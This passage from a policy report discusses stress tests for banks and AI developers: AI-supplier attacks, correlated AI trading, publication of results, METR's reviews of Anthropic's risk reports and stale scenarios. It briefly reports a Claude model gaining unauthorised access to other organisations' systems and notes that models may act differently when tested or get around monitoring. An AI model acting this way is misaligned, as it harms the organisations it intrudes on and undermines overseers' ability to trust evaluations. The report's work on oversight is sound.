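The 2027 plan mainly covers operational disruption, so it fits the attack scenario best. The Bank's current test and an industry simulation in October both dealt with a failed cloud provider, which is close to the supplier scenario. The programme has no confirmed test of trading by AI systems yet. Claims Journal reports that AI turmoil is one option for the Bank's next "system-wide exploratory scenario", which tests how banks, insurers and investors affect one another, but that the Bank has not decided. The current exercise of that type, on private markets, includes a fall in the valuations of AI companies, which would hurt a bank as an investor or lender even if it used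 no AI.

### When attackers have better tools

In non-binding practices published in November, the regulators warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a software company releases a fix for a flaw, which also reveals the flaw to criminals, and a bank takes 14 days to check and install the fix. The bank finishes with six days to spare if criminals need 20 days to build a working attack, but it is exposed for 11 days if AI lets them build one in three.

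A scenario could set the period at three days, and each bank would say how it would respond. A bank might install the repair sooner, at the risk of breaking something else, or disconnect the affected system and serve customers another way. Disconnecting also causes problems for other firms. One of the main lessons of the 2024 test was that firms need to understand what happens when they cut their links to the shared systems that settle payments and trades.

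Workshops can't show whether the bank would notice the intruder. The Bank of England tests that through a separate programme called CBEST, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm. CBEST is the nearest thing in finance to the nuclear regulator's mock attacks, and the Bank of England is updating it to reflect what attackers can do with AI.

### When every firm's AI sells at once

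In this scenario, many AI systems respond to the same information in the same way, which is dangerous even if each system works exactly as its owner intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee thinks this could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, the paper that proposes a stress test for financial firms with similar AI models, tries to put a number on the danger. In its model, AI traders receive signals that share some of the same errors. When they sell, the price falls. The fall affects the companies whose value the AI is trying to predict, and it enters the data on which developers retrain the systems, so the prediction partly makes itself come true and leads to more selling. The strength of this loop is

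*r = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′*

where φ is the share of institutions that rely on AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, β is how strongly prices feed back into the thing predicted, and λ′ is how far trading moves the price. Each round of losses is r times the previous one, so the total is

*first loss × (1 + r + r² + …) = first loss ÷ (1 − r)*

The paper's estimates are 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ and 0.28 for β. These give an r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses in a severe crash 18% to 54% larger.

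Where the increase falls in that range can decide whether a bank passes. The bank in the earlier example starts with capital of 12, loses 5 and needs 4.5 to pass. If that loss came from a market crash, an 18% increase would raise it to 5.9 and leave the bank with 6.1, enough to pass. A 54% increase would raise it to 7.7 and leave 4.3, so the bank would fail.

The evidence for these numbers is much weaker than the algebra. The paper uses 99.5 million records of American investment managers' holdings. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% in 2013–16 to 52% in 2017–22. AI may have contributed, but so may index investing and the growth of a few technology companies. The paper controls for some of these influences but acknowledges that it cannot rule out all of them. The holdings data are also quarterly, so they can't show what AI systems do in the worst hour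 of a crash. The paper's figures for price movements within a day come from the model itself.

The estimate that 70% of institutions rely on AI comes from the growing similarity of their portfolios, not from a count of AI systems. The British survey suggests that few firms yet let AI act freely. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that could act within set limits, but only 22% had given agents conditional autonomy and 2% broad autonomy. If φ, the share of institutions relying on AI, were 35% instead of 70%, r would fall by at least half, and the extra loss at the top of the range would be no more than about 21%.

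In the model, λ′ falls as more institutions adopt AI, which raises r in the formula. The paper describes this as the market becoming more fragile. But by the paper's definition, a lower λ means that each trade moves the price less, which ought to weaken a feedback loop that works through prices. A regulator should resolve this apparent contradiction before using the formula to set any bank's capital.

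A supervisor could test for similarity without the formula by showing every large firm's system the same 1,000 invented market situations and counting how often most of the systems decided to sell. No firm could do this alone, because it would need access to its competitors' systems. The Bank is already working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios.

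Such a test should also check whether people could take over from the AI. The paper argues that traders who rely on AI gradually lose their own judgment, so a firm that switched off its system in a crisis might not regain its earlier variety of opinion. An examiner could make a firm trade for a day without AI and see how well it performed.

### When a shared supplier fails

A well-defended bank can still depend on a poorly defended AI supplier. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on such a supplier. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation has 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, all invented. Some suppliers serve only a few banks, but the largest serves 194.

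In the simulation, an attacker compromises one supplier, perhaps by slipping malicious code into an update. Each day, the problem has a 10% chance of spreading to any other supplier that shares a customer with the first, and each compromised supplier has an 18% chance of repairing itself. Banks that use compromised suppliers gradually become more impaired. They pass losses to banks that have lent them money, and a bank defaults when these losses use up too much of its capital.

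Leytes offers six scenarios as a possible menu for supervisors, with these average results:

| Scenario | Banks impaired at the peak | Loss, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One minor supplier | 12 | 0 |
| One mid-ranking supplier | 71 | 194 |
| One leading supplier | 128 | 1,612 |
| One leading supplier, with banks more closely linked | 141 | 2,113 |
| One leading supplier, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 | 2,342 |
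| Two leading suppliers at once | 187 | 3,021 |

Concentration matters more than the number of suppliers attacked. In Leytes's scenario with ten minor suppliers compromised together, only about 27 banks became impaired and the average loss was close to zero. Doubling the repair time raised the loss from compromising a leading supplier by 45%. Leytes therefore wants supervisors to negotiate firm repair deadlines with the most important suppliers, which would give a test of suppliers a pass mark measured in days.

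The dollar figures deserve little weight, and Leytes warns against reading them as forecasts for real institutions. Much of the damage comes from the assumption that a compromise spreads easily between suppliers. The average supplier shares a bank with about 41 others, so early in an outbreak a compromised supplier would infect roughly

*0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 = 22.8*

others before it recovered. It is hard to see why. If a bank buys models from two AI companies, a malicious update at one does not normally give the attacker a way into the other. A more realistic simulation would allow the attack to spread only where suppliers shared software, computers or passwords, and would probably produce much smaller losses.

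The order of events is more useful to someone writing a scenario. In Leytes's case study of a malicious update, the supplier's error rate rises on the first day, but no bank knows why. For the next three days, fraud checks miss more crimes, but nobody records a loss. The number of impaired banks peaks on day 12. A cloud outage is obvious within minutes. A bank that handled the Bank of England's cloud scenario well might still trust corrupted AI results for a week, so the two failures need separate tests.

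### Can regulators test the suppliers?

The Bank cannot make an AI company take part in CORST. It invites unregulated organisations to join as observers and advisers, which could improve a scenario but would not show whether a supplier was ready for it.

The UK's critical third parties regime, set up in 2024, could be used to require more. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. The financial regulators can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms and require it to test whether those services would survive a severe disruption. For an AI developer, that might mean showing that banks would still have a working model after an attack on its main data centre.

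In January the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any major AI or cloud provider. The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. As of April it had designated none, so the regime had not yet subjected any AI supplier to testing.

Designation would also leave much of a developer's business untested. The regime focuses on continuity of service to the financial sector, so a developer could do well under it while leaving the weights of an unreleased model poorly protected. A financial regulator's aim of keeping a model running can even conflict with another regulator's aim of ensuring that the developer can withdraw a dangerous model within hours.

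A joint exercise could use one scenario to test both an AI developer and the banks that use its model. It could begin with a sudden withdrawal like Anthropic's in June 2026. AI examiners would time how long the developer took to cut off access, and bank examiners would see whether payments and fraud checks continued without the model. If banks had a substitute ready, the developer could more easily switch off a dangerous model promptly.

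### Plans outside the UK

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns about growing cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers, and includes a special study of AI and cyber risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report which technology companies they depend on, so European supervisors already have some of the information that a supplier test would need. Leytes suggests combining these reports into a map that shows which suppliers serve the most banks, then running scenarios for the most important ones. The ECB has tested banks against a cyber attack before, but it does not appear to have announced a frontier AI scenario like the Bank of England's.

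American officials have discussed AI with banks but do not appear to have prescribed an AI scenario for them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 test was still about a recession. The US Treasury's Ashburn scenario includes a cloud outage but does not test whether banks could keep working.

Other industries seem to be further behind, with little beyond CISA's ungraded exercise for infrastructure operators. A hospital or power company that relies on AI could face the same supplier failure as a bank, so its regulator could reuse the scenario used for banks. The regulator would have to replace the financial measures with others, such as how many patients a hospital could treat safely while its AI was unavailable.

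## How much of the results should be made public?

The Bank of England publishes only general findings from its operational resilience tests, while the Federal Reserve publishes a result for every bank it tests. An authority that tested AI developers could do either, or something in between. Publishing a developer's result would put pressure on it to improve and let customers judge it for themselves, but could also show thieves which company to attack, and perhaps how.

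### What there is to publish

A test produces several kinds of information, which are useful to different people.

| Information | Who could use it well | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The public, and customers choosing a model | Thieves looking for the easiest target |
| Scores by firm | Investors and insurers comparing companies | Thieves, and companies that exaggerate small differences in their advertising |
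| Weaknesses found | Researchers, and rivals with the same weakness | Attackers, if the company has not yet repaired them |
| Remedy ordered | The public, to check that the regulator acted | Rivals who want to know how long a competing model will be delayed |

An authority can't fully separate the decision to publish stress test results from the decision to act on them. If it barred a developer from releasing its next model, customers would soon work out that the developer had failed, even if the result was officially secret.

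### Four existing practices

American bank regulators published each bank's stress-test result in 2009, but in 2011 the Federal Reserve began a new annual review of banks' capital plans without releasing individual results or naming the banks whose plans it had rejected. Some of those banks then disclosed the rejections themselves. The Federal Reserve began publishing individual results in 2012, and in 2013 it also began naming the banks whose plans it rejected and briefly giving its reasons. Its stress-test disclosures came to include each bank's projected losses on loans, securities and trading.

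The nuclear regulator withholds most of its results. It tells Congress how many mock attacks succeeded each year but doesn't publish how the attackers got in, because that would help real attackers. People can therefore see roughly how well the industry as a whole is defended, but not how well their local plant is.

Publishing anonymised totals, as in the terrorism-insurance data call, would not conceal individual results with about five frontier developers. If an authority announced that one unnamed company had failed, the four that passed would probably say so, which would identify the fifth.

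For AI, the EU and California rely on reports to officials and limited publication, such as the summaries that the EU Code sometimes requires. Singer and colleagues describe California's law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Officials can use confidential evidence for that purpose, but independent researchers cannot check it. Developers write the documents in both places, so neither system yet publishes the results of a test that an authority designed.

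### What investors learned from bank results

If investors already knew everything in a stress test, publishing it would not move prices. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) examines nine dates up to 2015 when the Federal Reserve released results. For each bank, it calculates an "abnormal return", which is roughly the change in the bank's share price that market-wide movements did not explain.

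Earlier studies had averaged these returns and found an effect on some dates but not on others. But if one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero even though investors have changed their minds about both. Flannery and his co-authors therefore also averaged the size of the movements, ignoring their direction, and found that they were significantly larger than usual on most of the dates.

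Trading volume was also more than 1% above its expected level on a typical disclosure date. The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults, moved by more than 4% relative to an index, but the difference was statistically significant only in 2009. Market reactions were stronger for banks that were riskier or had more debt.

Share prices might have responded to news about the banks' health, or to news about how the Federal Reserve would treat them. To separate the two, Flannery and colleagues studied large banks that the Federal Reserve did not test. Size determined which banks had to take the test, so if investors were mainly reacting to regulation, share prices should have moved most at the largest untested banks, but size made no significant difference. The largest moves were at untested banks whose shares usually rose and fell with those of the tested banks, so the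 results seem to have contained news about the industry's condition.

The study also looked for harm and found little. Analysts did not stop covering the tested banks, and their forecasts did not get worse. Banks did not noticeably shift their lending towards loans with low projected losses, or lend less to one another. But few banks failed after 2009, and the period was fairly calm, so the effects could be different in a crisis. The study also had only broad figures for each bank's loans. Two of its authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that runs the tests. A later New York Fed analysis by Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller found that disclosures still provided new information.

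### When disclosure does harm

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, explain how publication could backfire. It can prevent banks from sharing risks. Two banks that don't know which of them will run short of cash may agree to help each other, but once a test shows which is weaker, the stronger one has less reason to agree. Publication can also lead managers to make worse decisions to look good in the test. Depositors may overreact to the results, because one who thinks a bank is sound may still withdraw money if others seem likely to panic. And traders may do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

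Goldstein and Sapra favour disclosure on balance because it makes the financial system more stable, although it may make individual banks less efficient. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they want the published results to include detailed figures on each bank's exposures, so that investors can see whether it "cheated" to pass.

Some of these drawbacks have counterparts in AI. A developer that expects its result to be published may be less willing to tell rivals about an attack it has suffered, and customers who see an official pass may stop paying for their own tests. Developers may also be less frank with examiners. In *Disclosure of stress test results*, Berlin models a regulator that can keep its findings secret but cannot hide how it intervenes. To get the truth from banks, this regulator has to be lenient with those that admit to being risky. Investors expect this leniency,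 so they charge the banks more to borrow. In the model, secrecy is less attractive when the regulator's own measurements are poor, as an AI regulator's would be at first. This is presumably because a regulator that cannot catch lies must offer more leniency to get the truth.

### Why the market evidence may not carry over

Investors care about a bank's capital because they lose money if the bank fails. Most victims of a stolen or uncontrolled AI model would be outside the company, so a developer's share price might barely react to a serious security failure, or might fall only because the regulator had delayed a profitable product. A developer inside a large company such as Google has no separate share price to study. If five developers were each tested once a year, researchers would wait a long time for enough results to find a pattern.

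Publishing the results also helped repair weak banks in 2009, because investors could quickly supply the capital those banks lacked. A developer's weak security takes longer to repair, and published results would show thieves which developers to target in the meantime.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one of five developers has weak security, and a thief makes a single attempt at a random time in the year. The thief has a 50% chance of success against the weak company and 5% against any other. Without published results, the thief chooses at random and succeeds with a probability of

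*(50% + 4 × 5%) ÷ 5 = 14%*

If the authority names the weak company on the first day, the thief's chance rises to 50% until the company repairs its defences and then falls to 5%. If f is the fraction of the year that the repairs take, the overall chance is

*f × 50% + (1 − f) × 5%*

This equals 14% when f is 0.2 (about ten weeks). So naming a company that would otherwise have stayed weak all year reduces the danger only if the publicity makes it finish the repairs in less than ten weeks. A regulator that could force equally fast repairs in private would reduce the danger further. The argument for naming companies immediately is therefore stronger when the regulator has few powers or when thieves already know which companies are weak.

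### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risks from its own models and has shown fuller versions to the evaluators at METR. The differences give some idea of what the public versions leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report raised the company's rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

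In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

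Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That matters because limited abilities stop being a protection as models improve.

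Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. The terms have since improved. In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

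Redaction still removed important evidence from METR's next major publication. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

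A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, and Anthropic refused to give it the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

A short summary of results can hide how close a developer is to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated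 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers no idea how close the figure was to two. Publishing only that a developer passed a stress test would have the same defect, because a developer that scored 1.97 against a limit of 2 would look no different from one that scored 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

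### Publication, secrecy and the courses between

The best argument for publishing results is that most of the people a developer endangers are outside the company and have no other way to find out how well it protects them. Publication also lets researchers and legislators monitor the regulator, because they can see if examiners pass a company that later suffers an obvious failure or soften the test every year. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can survive admitting weaknesses. Its August report disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company had failed to notice for eleven months.

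The strongest case for secrecy concerns the details of weaknesses that haven't been fixed. Banks' projected losses can be published without helping thieves, but a description of how testers reached a model's weights is close to a set of instructions for stealing them. Commercial secrets also deserve some protection, partly for safety reasons, since a method that speeds up one AI company's research could speed up everyone's. But a developer can use the same argument to hide embarrassing facts, and outsiders who see only the redacted report can't tell whether the secrecy is justified.

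Delay would solve much of the first problem. In 2009 the regulators gave banks their results privately on 24 April, according to press reports at the time, and published them on 7 May. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, thought this plan made sense, although he doubted that the regulators could hold out for even ten days. He favoured publication because he thought it had a small chance of causing a panic and a much larger chance of making markets better informed. An AI developer would need a delay of months rather than days. The authority could publish the weaknesses once the developer had passed a second test, or after a fixed period if it had not. The deadline would stop a company from keeping a bad result secret by never making the repairs. Other developers could receive the technical details earlier, in confidence, because they may have the same weaknesses.

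A cleared outside reviewer could examine secrets that never become safe to publish. METR plays a similar role at Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its eleven weeks of work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and METR has published criticism of the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on an earlier report from February, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

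Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover problems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. The set contained a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed the case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Gyges's objections are mostly about who appoints the reviewer. A government could choose and pay the reviewer itself, and grant access that the developer could not withdraw. The law could let the developer ask for redactions but leave the decision to the regulator. The reviewer would then publish a statement on whether the hidden evidence supported the public result and whether the developer had passed comfortably or only just.

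## Would the scenarios be out of date before the test was run?

Stress test results are only as useful as the scenario behind them. A scenario for an AI developer is based on assumptions about what AI can do, who has it and how well defences work. The objection is that at least one of these assumptions may become wrong between when officials write the scenario and when a company is tested on it, so the company could pass a test that no longer reflects current dangers.

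Going out of date is a serious problem for a scenario that fixes every detail in advance, but much less of a problem if officials leave the fast-changing details open until the day of the test.

### How much changes during one test

The 2026 US bank test took about eight months, from the draft scenario in October 2025 to the results in June. Banks had until 1 December to comment on the draft, according to *Banks grapple with Fed’s double deadline on stress-test plans* (2025), and the Federal Reserve had to give them the final scenario by 15 February.

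Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. An AI regulator that had followed the bank timetable would have seen a new leading model at every stage:

| Stage | Date | Best model on the index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
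| Draft scenario | End of October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| Comments due | 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| Deadline for the final scenario | 15 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| Results | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The rise of 12 points is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and well outside the margin of error. It is also faster than the average since September 2024 of 14 points a year, or about 9 in eight months. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 then reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

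Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, have risen even more. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model got 8% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It used tools, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

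These figures do not show that AI became more dangerous at the same rate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A scenario writer therefore cannot infer an attacker's abilities directly from benchmark scores, but should expect those abilities to change during the cycle.

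Access to AI changes quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. If only a few companies had a model with some dangerous ability when officials drafted a scenario in October, anyone might be able to download a similar model by February, when the final version was due.

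Assumptions about defences can also fail. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which is safe only if attackers take longer to exploit the flaw than users wait for the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A scenario that gave defenders two weeks before an attack would have been too easy.

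### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

The best-documented case of a stale stress test comes from American housing finance. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base the two companies' capital requirements on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to write the rule, which came into force in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

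The test measured whether each company would still have capital after ten bad years. House prices in the scenario moved as they had in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. A statistical model, which OFHEO had estimated from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, then predicted how many borrowers would default.

Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, based on their reported figures. In September the government deemed them insolvent and took control. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The model predicted that about 0.5% of these loans would default over two years. The actual rate was 2% at the end of 2007 and reached 2.5% in 2008.

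The main reason was that OFHEO never re-estimated the model. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely, but the official model still used the old relationship.

Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter with data from the previous seven years, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. With the original model, projected losses on these mortgages did not exceed the legal minimum for capital until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies were already collapsing. With the re-estimated model, they exceeded it three quarters earlier. When the model also used better data, such as local unemployment, and the fall in house prices that actually occurred, they exceeded it in the third quarter of 2006. This last result relies on hindsight,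 because nobody at OFHEO could have known how far prices would fall.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by almost 18%, compared with 11% in the scenario according to Frame and colleagues (not the 13% cited earlier). They do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee such a deep fall, which surprised most of the market. But they criticise it for assuming that prices would rise slightly during the first two and a half years of the scenario, because new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

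Even with a perfect model, the test would have had another weakness, because it covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Similarly, a test of an AI developer's current models may provide little information about the model it finishes next month.

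### Why nobody updated it

The law required OFHEO to take public comments on the test and to make it specific enough for anyone to reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter as part of the rule. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could then work out how much capital they would need, but OFHEO could not significantly change the model without a cumbersome legal process.

Frame and colleagues think politics also discouraged changes. The two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, an initial version of its 2005 budget would have withheld money until its director was replaced. OFHEO therefore had little reason to start a dispute over parameters, though it is hard to know how much each obstacle mattered.

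The Federal Reserve's recent reforms open its models to public comment, which brings it somewhat closer to OFHEO's approach. In its 2025 proposal, it also asked whether to write the models into its regulations. That arrangement helped to keep OFHEO's test from changing, although the Federal Reserve has to produce a new scenario for each test.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation, because developers could reasonably demand to know the rules in advance. It would have one advantage over OFHEO, which needed a model to convert falling house prices into losses. In a live exercise, the company's current staff respond using its current systems, so examiners can observe the result directly and have no equations to update, although the attackers and the event in the scenario can still be out of date.

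### One scenario after eight months

Suppose officials write a scenario in October in which a gang downloads an AI model and uses it to break into a developer's systems through a newly discovered software flaw. The gang copies the weights of the developer's best model and starts selling access to it. The developer takes the test the following June.

| Detail | As written in October | What may be true in June |
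|---|---|---|
| The gang's AI | It needs an expert's help to exploit the flaw | It can do so alone |
| Who has such a model | A few thousand skilled criminals | Anyone with a rented computer |
| Time available to install a fix | 14 days | Two days |
| The gang's budget | $1 million | The same money buys much more hacking |
| What the gang steals | The best model on the developer's servers that day | A newer model, with no need to change the text |
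| What the company must do | Notice the theft, shut out the gang and warn the authorities | The same |
| Who can order a shutdown at night | Someone on duty with the authority to do it | The same |

The first three details could be wrong within months. The budget will go out of date more slowly, and officials can correct for this by giving the testers current AI tools. The last three details might stay accurate for years, and they include much of what went wrong in the July incident at OpenAI. Better AI does not make them less important, although it may leave staff with less time.

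### Ways to keep a scenario current

Writing a new scenario every year is the simplest solution, and bank supervisors already know how to do it. It would prevent a repeat of OFHEO's long neglect if the regulator also revised its methods. But a company's result stands until the next one replaces it. A scenario drafted in October 2025 would produce results in June 2026 that people relied on until June 2027, when the scenario would be 20 months old. At the average pace since 2024, the best models would have gained

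*14 × 20 ÷ 12 = 23 points*

which is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

A regulator could instead revise the scenario whenever AI crossed a capability threshold. An automatic trigger would spare the regulator from choosing when to upset the industry, but the threshold would be hard to choose. A trigger set at every 5 points on Epoch's index would go off about every four months, before a test on the bank timetable could finish. An overall score may also be the wrong measure. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. For a scenario about theft, a better trigger would be a specific hacking ability, such as METR's sample tier for challenges that take an expert 40 hours. The regulator would also need results from unreleased models, or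 the trigger might go off months late.

Officials can avoid many of these problems by specifying the damage and leaving out how AI caused it. The scenario might begin: "A complete copy of your best model is running on computers abroad, and the thieves still have working passwords." The test would be the same whether the thieves had used a human hacker, last year's AI or next year's. The US Treasury's Ashburn scenario similarly gives insurers the length of the cloud outage without relying on the details of the malware.

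However, such a scenario tests only the response, so a developer could pass without defences that would have prevented the theft. Even this test can depend on assumptions about AI, because the time limit should reflect how much harm thieves could do with the model in an hour, which will probably grow.

A test of prevention needs a realistic attacker, so officials would have to set some values at the last moment. The published text could specify that testers will use the most capable open-weight model available on the first day of the exercise. Developers and the public could comment on that rule months earlier, and the regulator would not need to consult again when a better model came out. The NRC similarly updates the secret details of the design basis threat without amending the public regulation.

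OFHEO's test partly used this approach. Congress had defined the interest-rate shock relative to rates over the previous nine months and three years, so the shock adjusted to current conditions every quarter, but the mortgage model did not. A formula keeps only the parts of a test that it covers up to date, and someone still has to check whether the formula makes sense. For instance, the rule about the testers' model would become too lenient if criminals stopped preferring open-weight models.

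A regulator could combine these methods by keeping a damage-based scenario for several years to test the response, and pairing it with an attack whose tools it chose on the day of the test. A capability trigger would then guard against changes that neither covered, such as a new way for agents to get around monitoring. This would answer most of the objection for theft and withdrawal. It would do less for loss of control, because nobody can be sure that the important features of such an event will stay the same.

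### What constant revision costs

If the scenario changes every year, the regulator cannot tell whether a company's result changed because of the company or because of the scenario. Bank tests already have this problem. The fall in capital projected for 2026 was smaller partly because of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates in the scenario.

Suppose a developer stops 12 of 20 mock attacks in its first test and 11 of 20 the next year, when the attackers have better AI. If examiners also repeat the first year's attacks with the old tools and the developer now stops 16, its defences have improved, but not fast enough to keep up with the attackers. Without the repeat, its security would seem to have become slightly worse, so the regulator needs both results. The old attacks show whether the developer's work is having an effect. The new ones show whether it is safe enough now, so only they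 should count towards a pass.

Measures of AI itself have the same problem. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index as 166, but by November Epoch was quoting 169. When Epoch earlier estimated the open-weight lag, it described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are only 3 points apart in its more recent table. A regulator that used the index as a trigger would have to specify which version counted.

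Repeating old scenarios takes examiners' time, and 20 attacks are too few to reveal small changes. The comparison also becomes less reliable with each repeat, because staff remember how the last attack worked and can prepare for it.

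## Could developers, or their models, game the test?

A firm games a test when it improves its result without reducing the risk the test is meant to measure. Banks have done this, and AI developers would have similar opportunities. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem bank supervisors never faced. Secrecy and outside testers can greatly reduce gaming by firms. Gaming by models is harder to prevent, but it mainly affects tests that depend on how a model behaves.

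### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

Banks have long known the Federal Reserve's scenario in advance, but not the full equations used to estimate losses from it. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its 21 models. It proposed to publish them every year, to consult the public before any material change, and to take comments on each year's scenarios.

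The banks' case is mainly about due process. A bad result raises the amount of capital a bank must hold, so banks want to see the rule and object to it before it applies to them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her complaint that the tests had "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful way to appeal. The Federal Reserve also said that banks could plan their lending better if they knew how each loan would count, and that outside economists might find mistakes in the models. A joint letter from the securities industry group SIFMA and other trade groups (2026) asked for consultation on every model change, however small.

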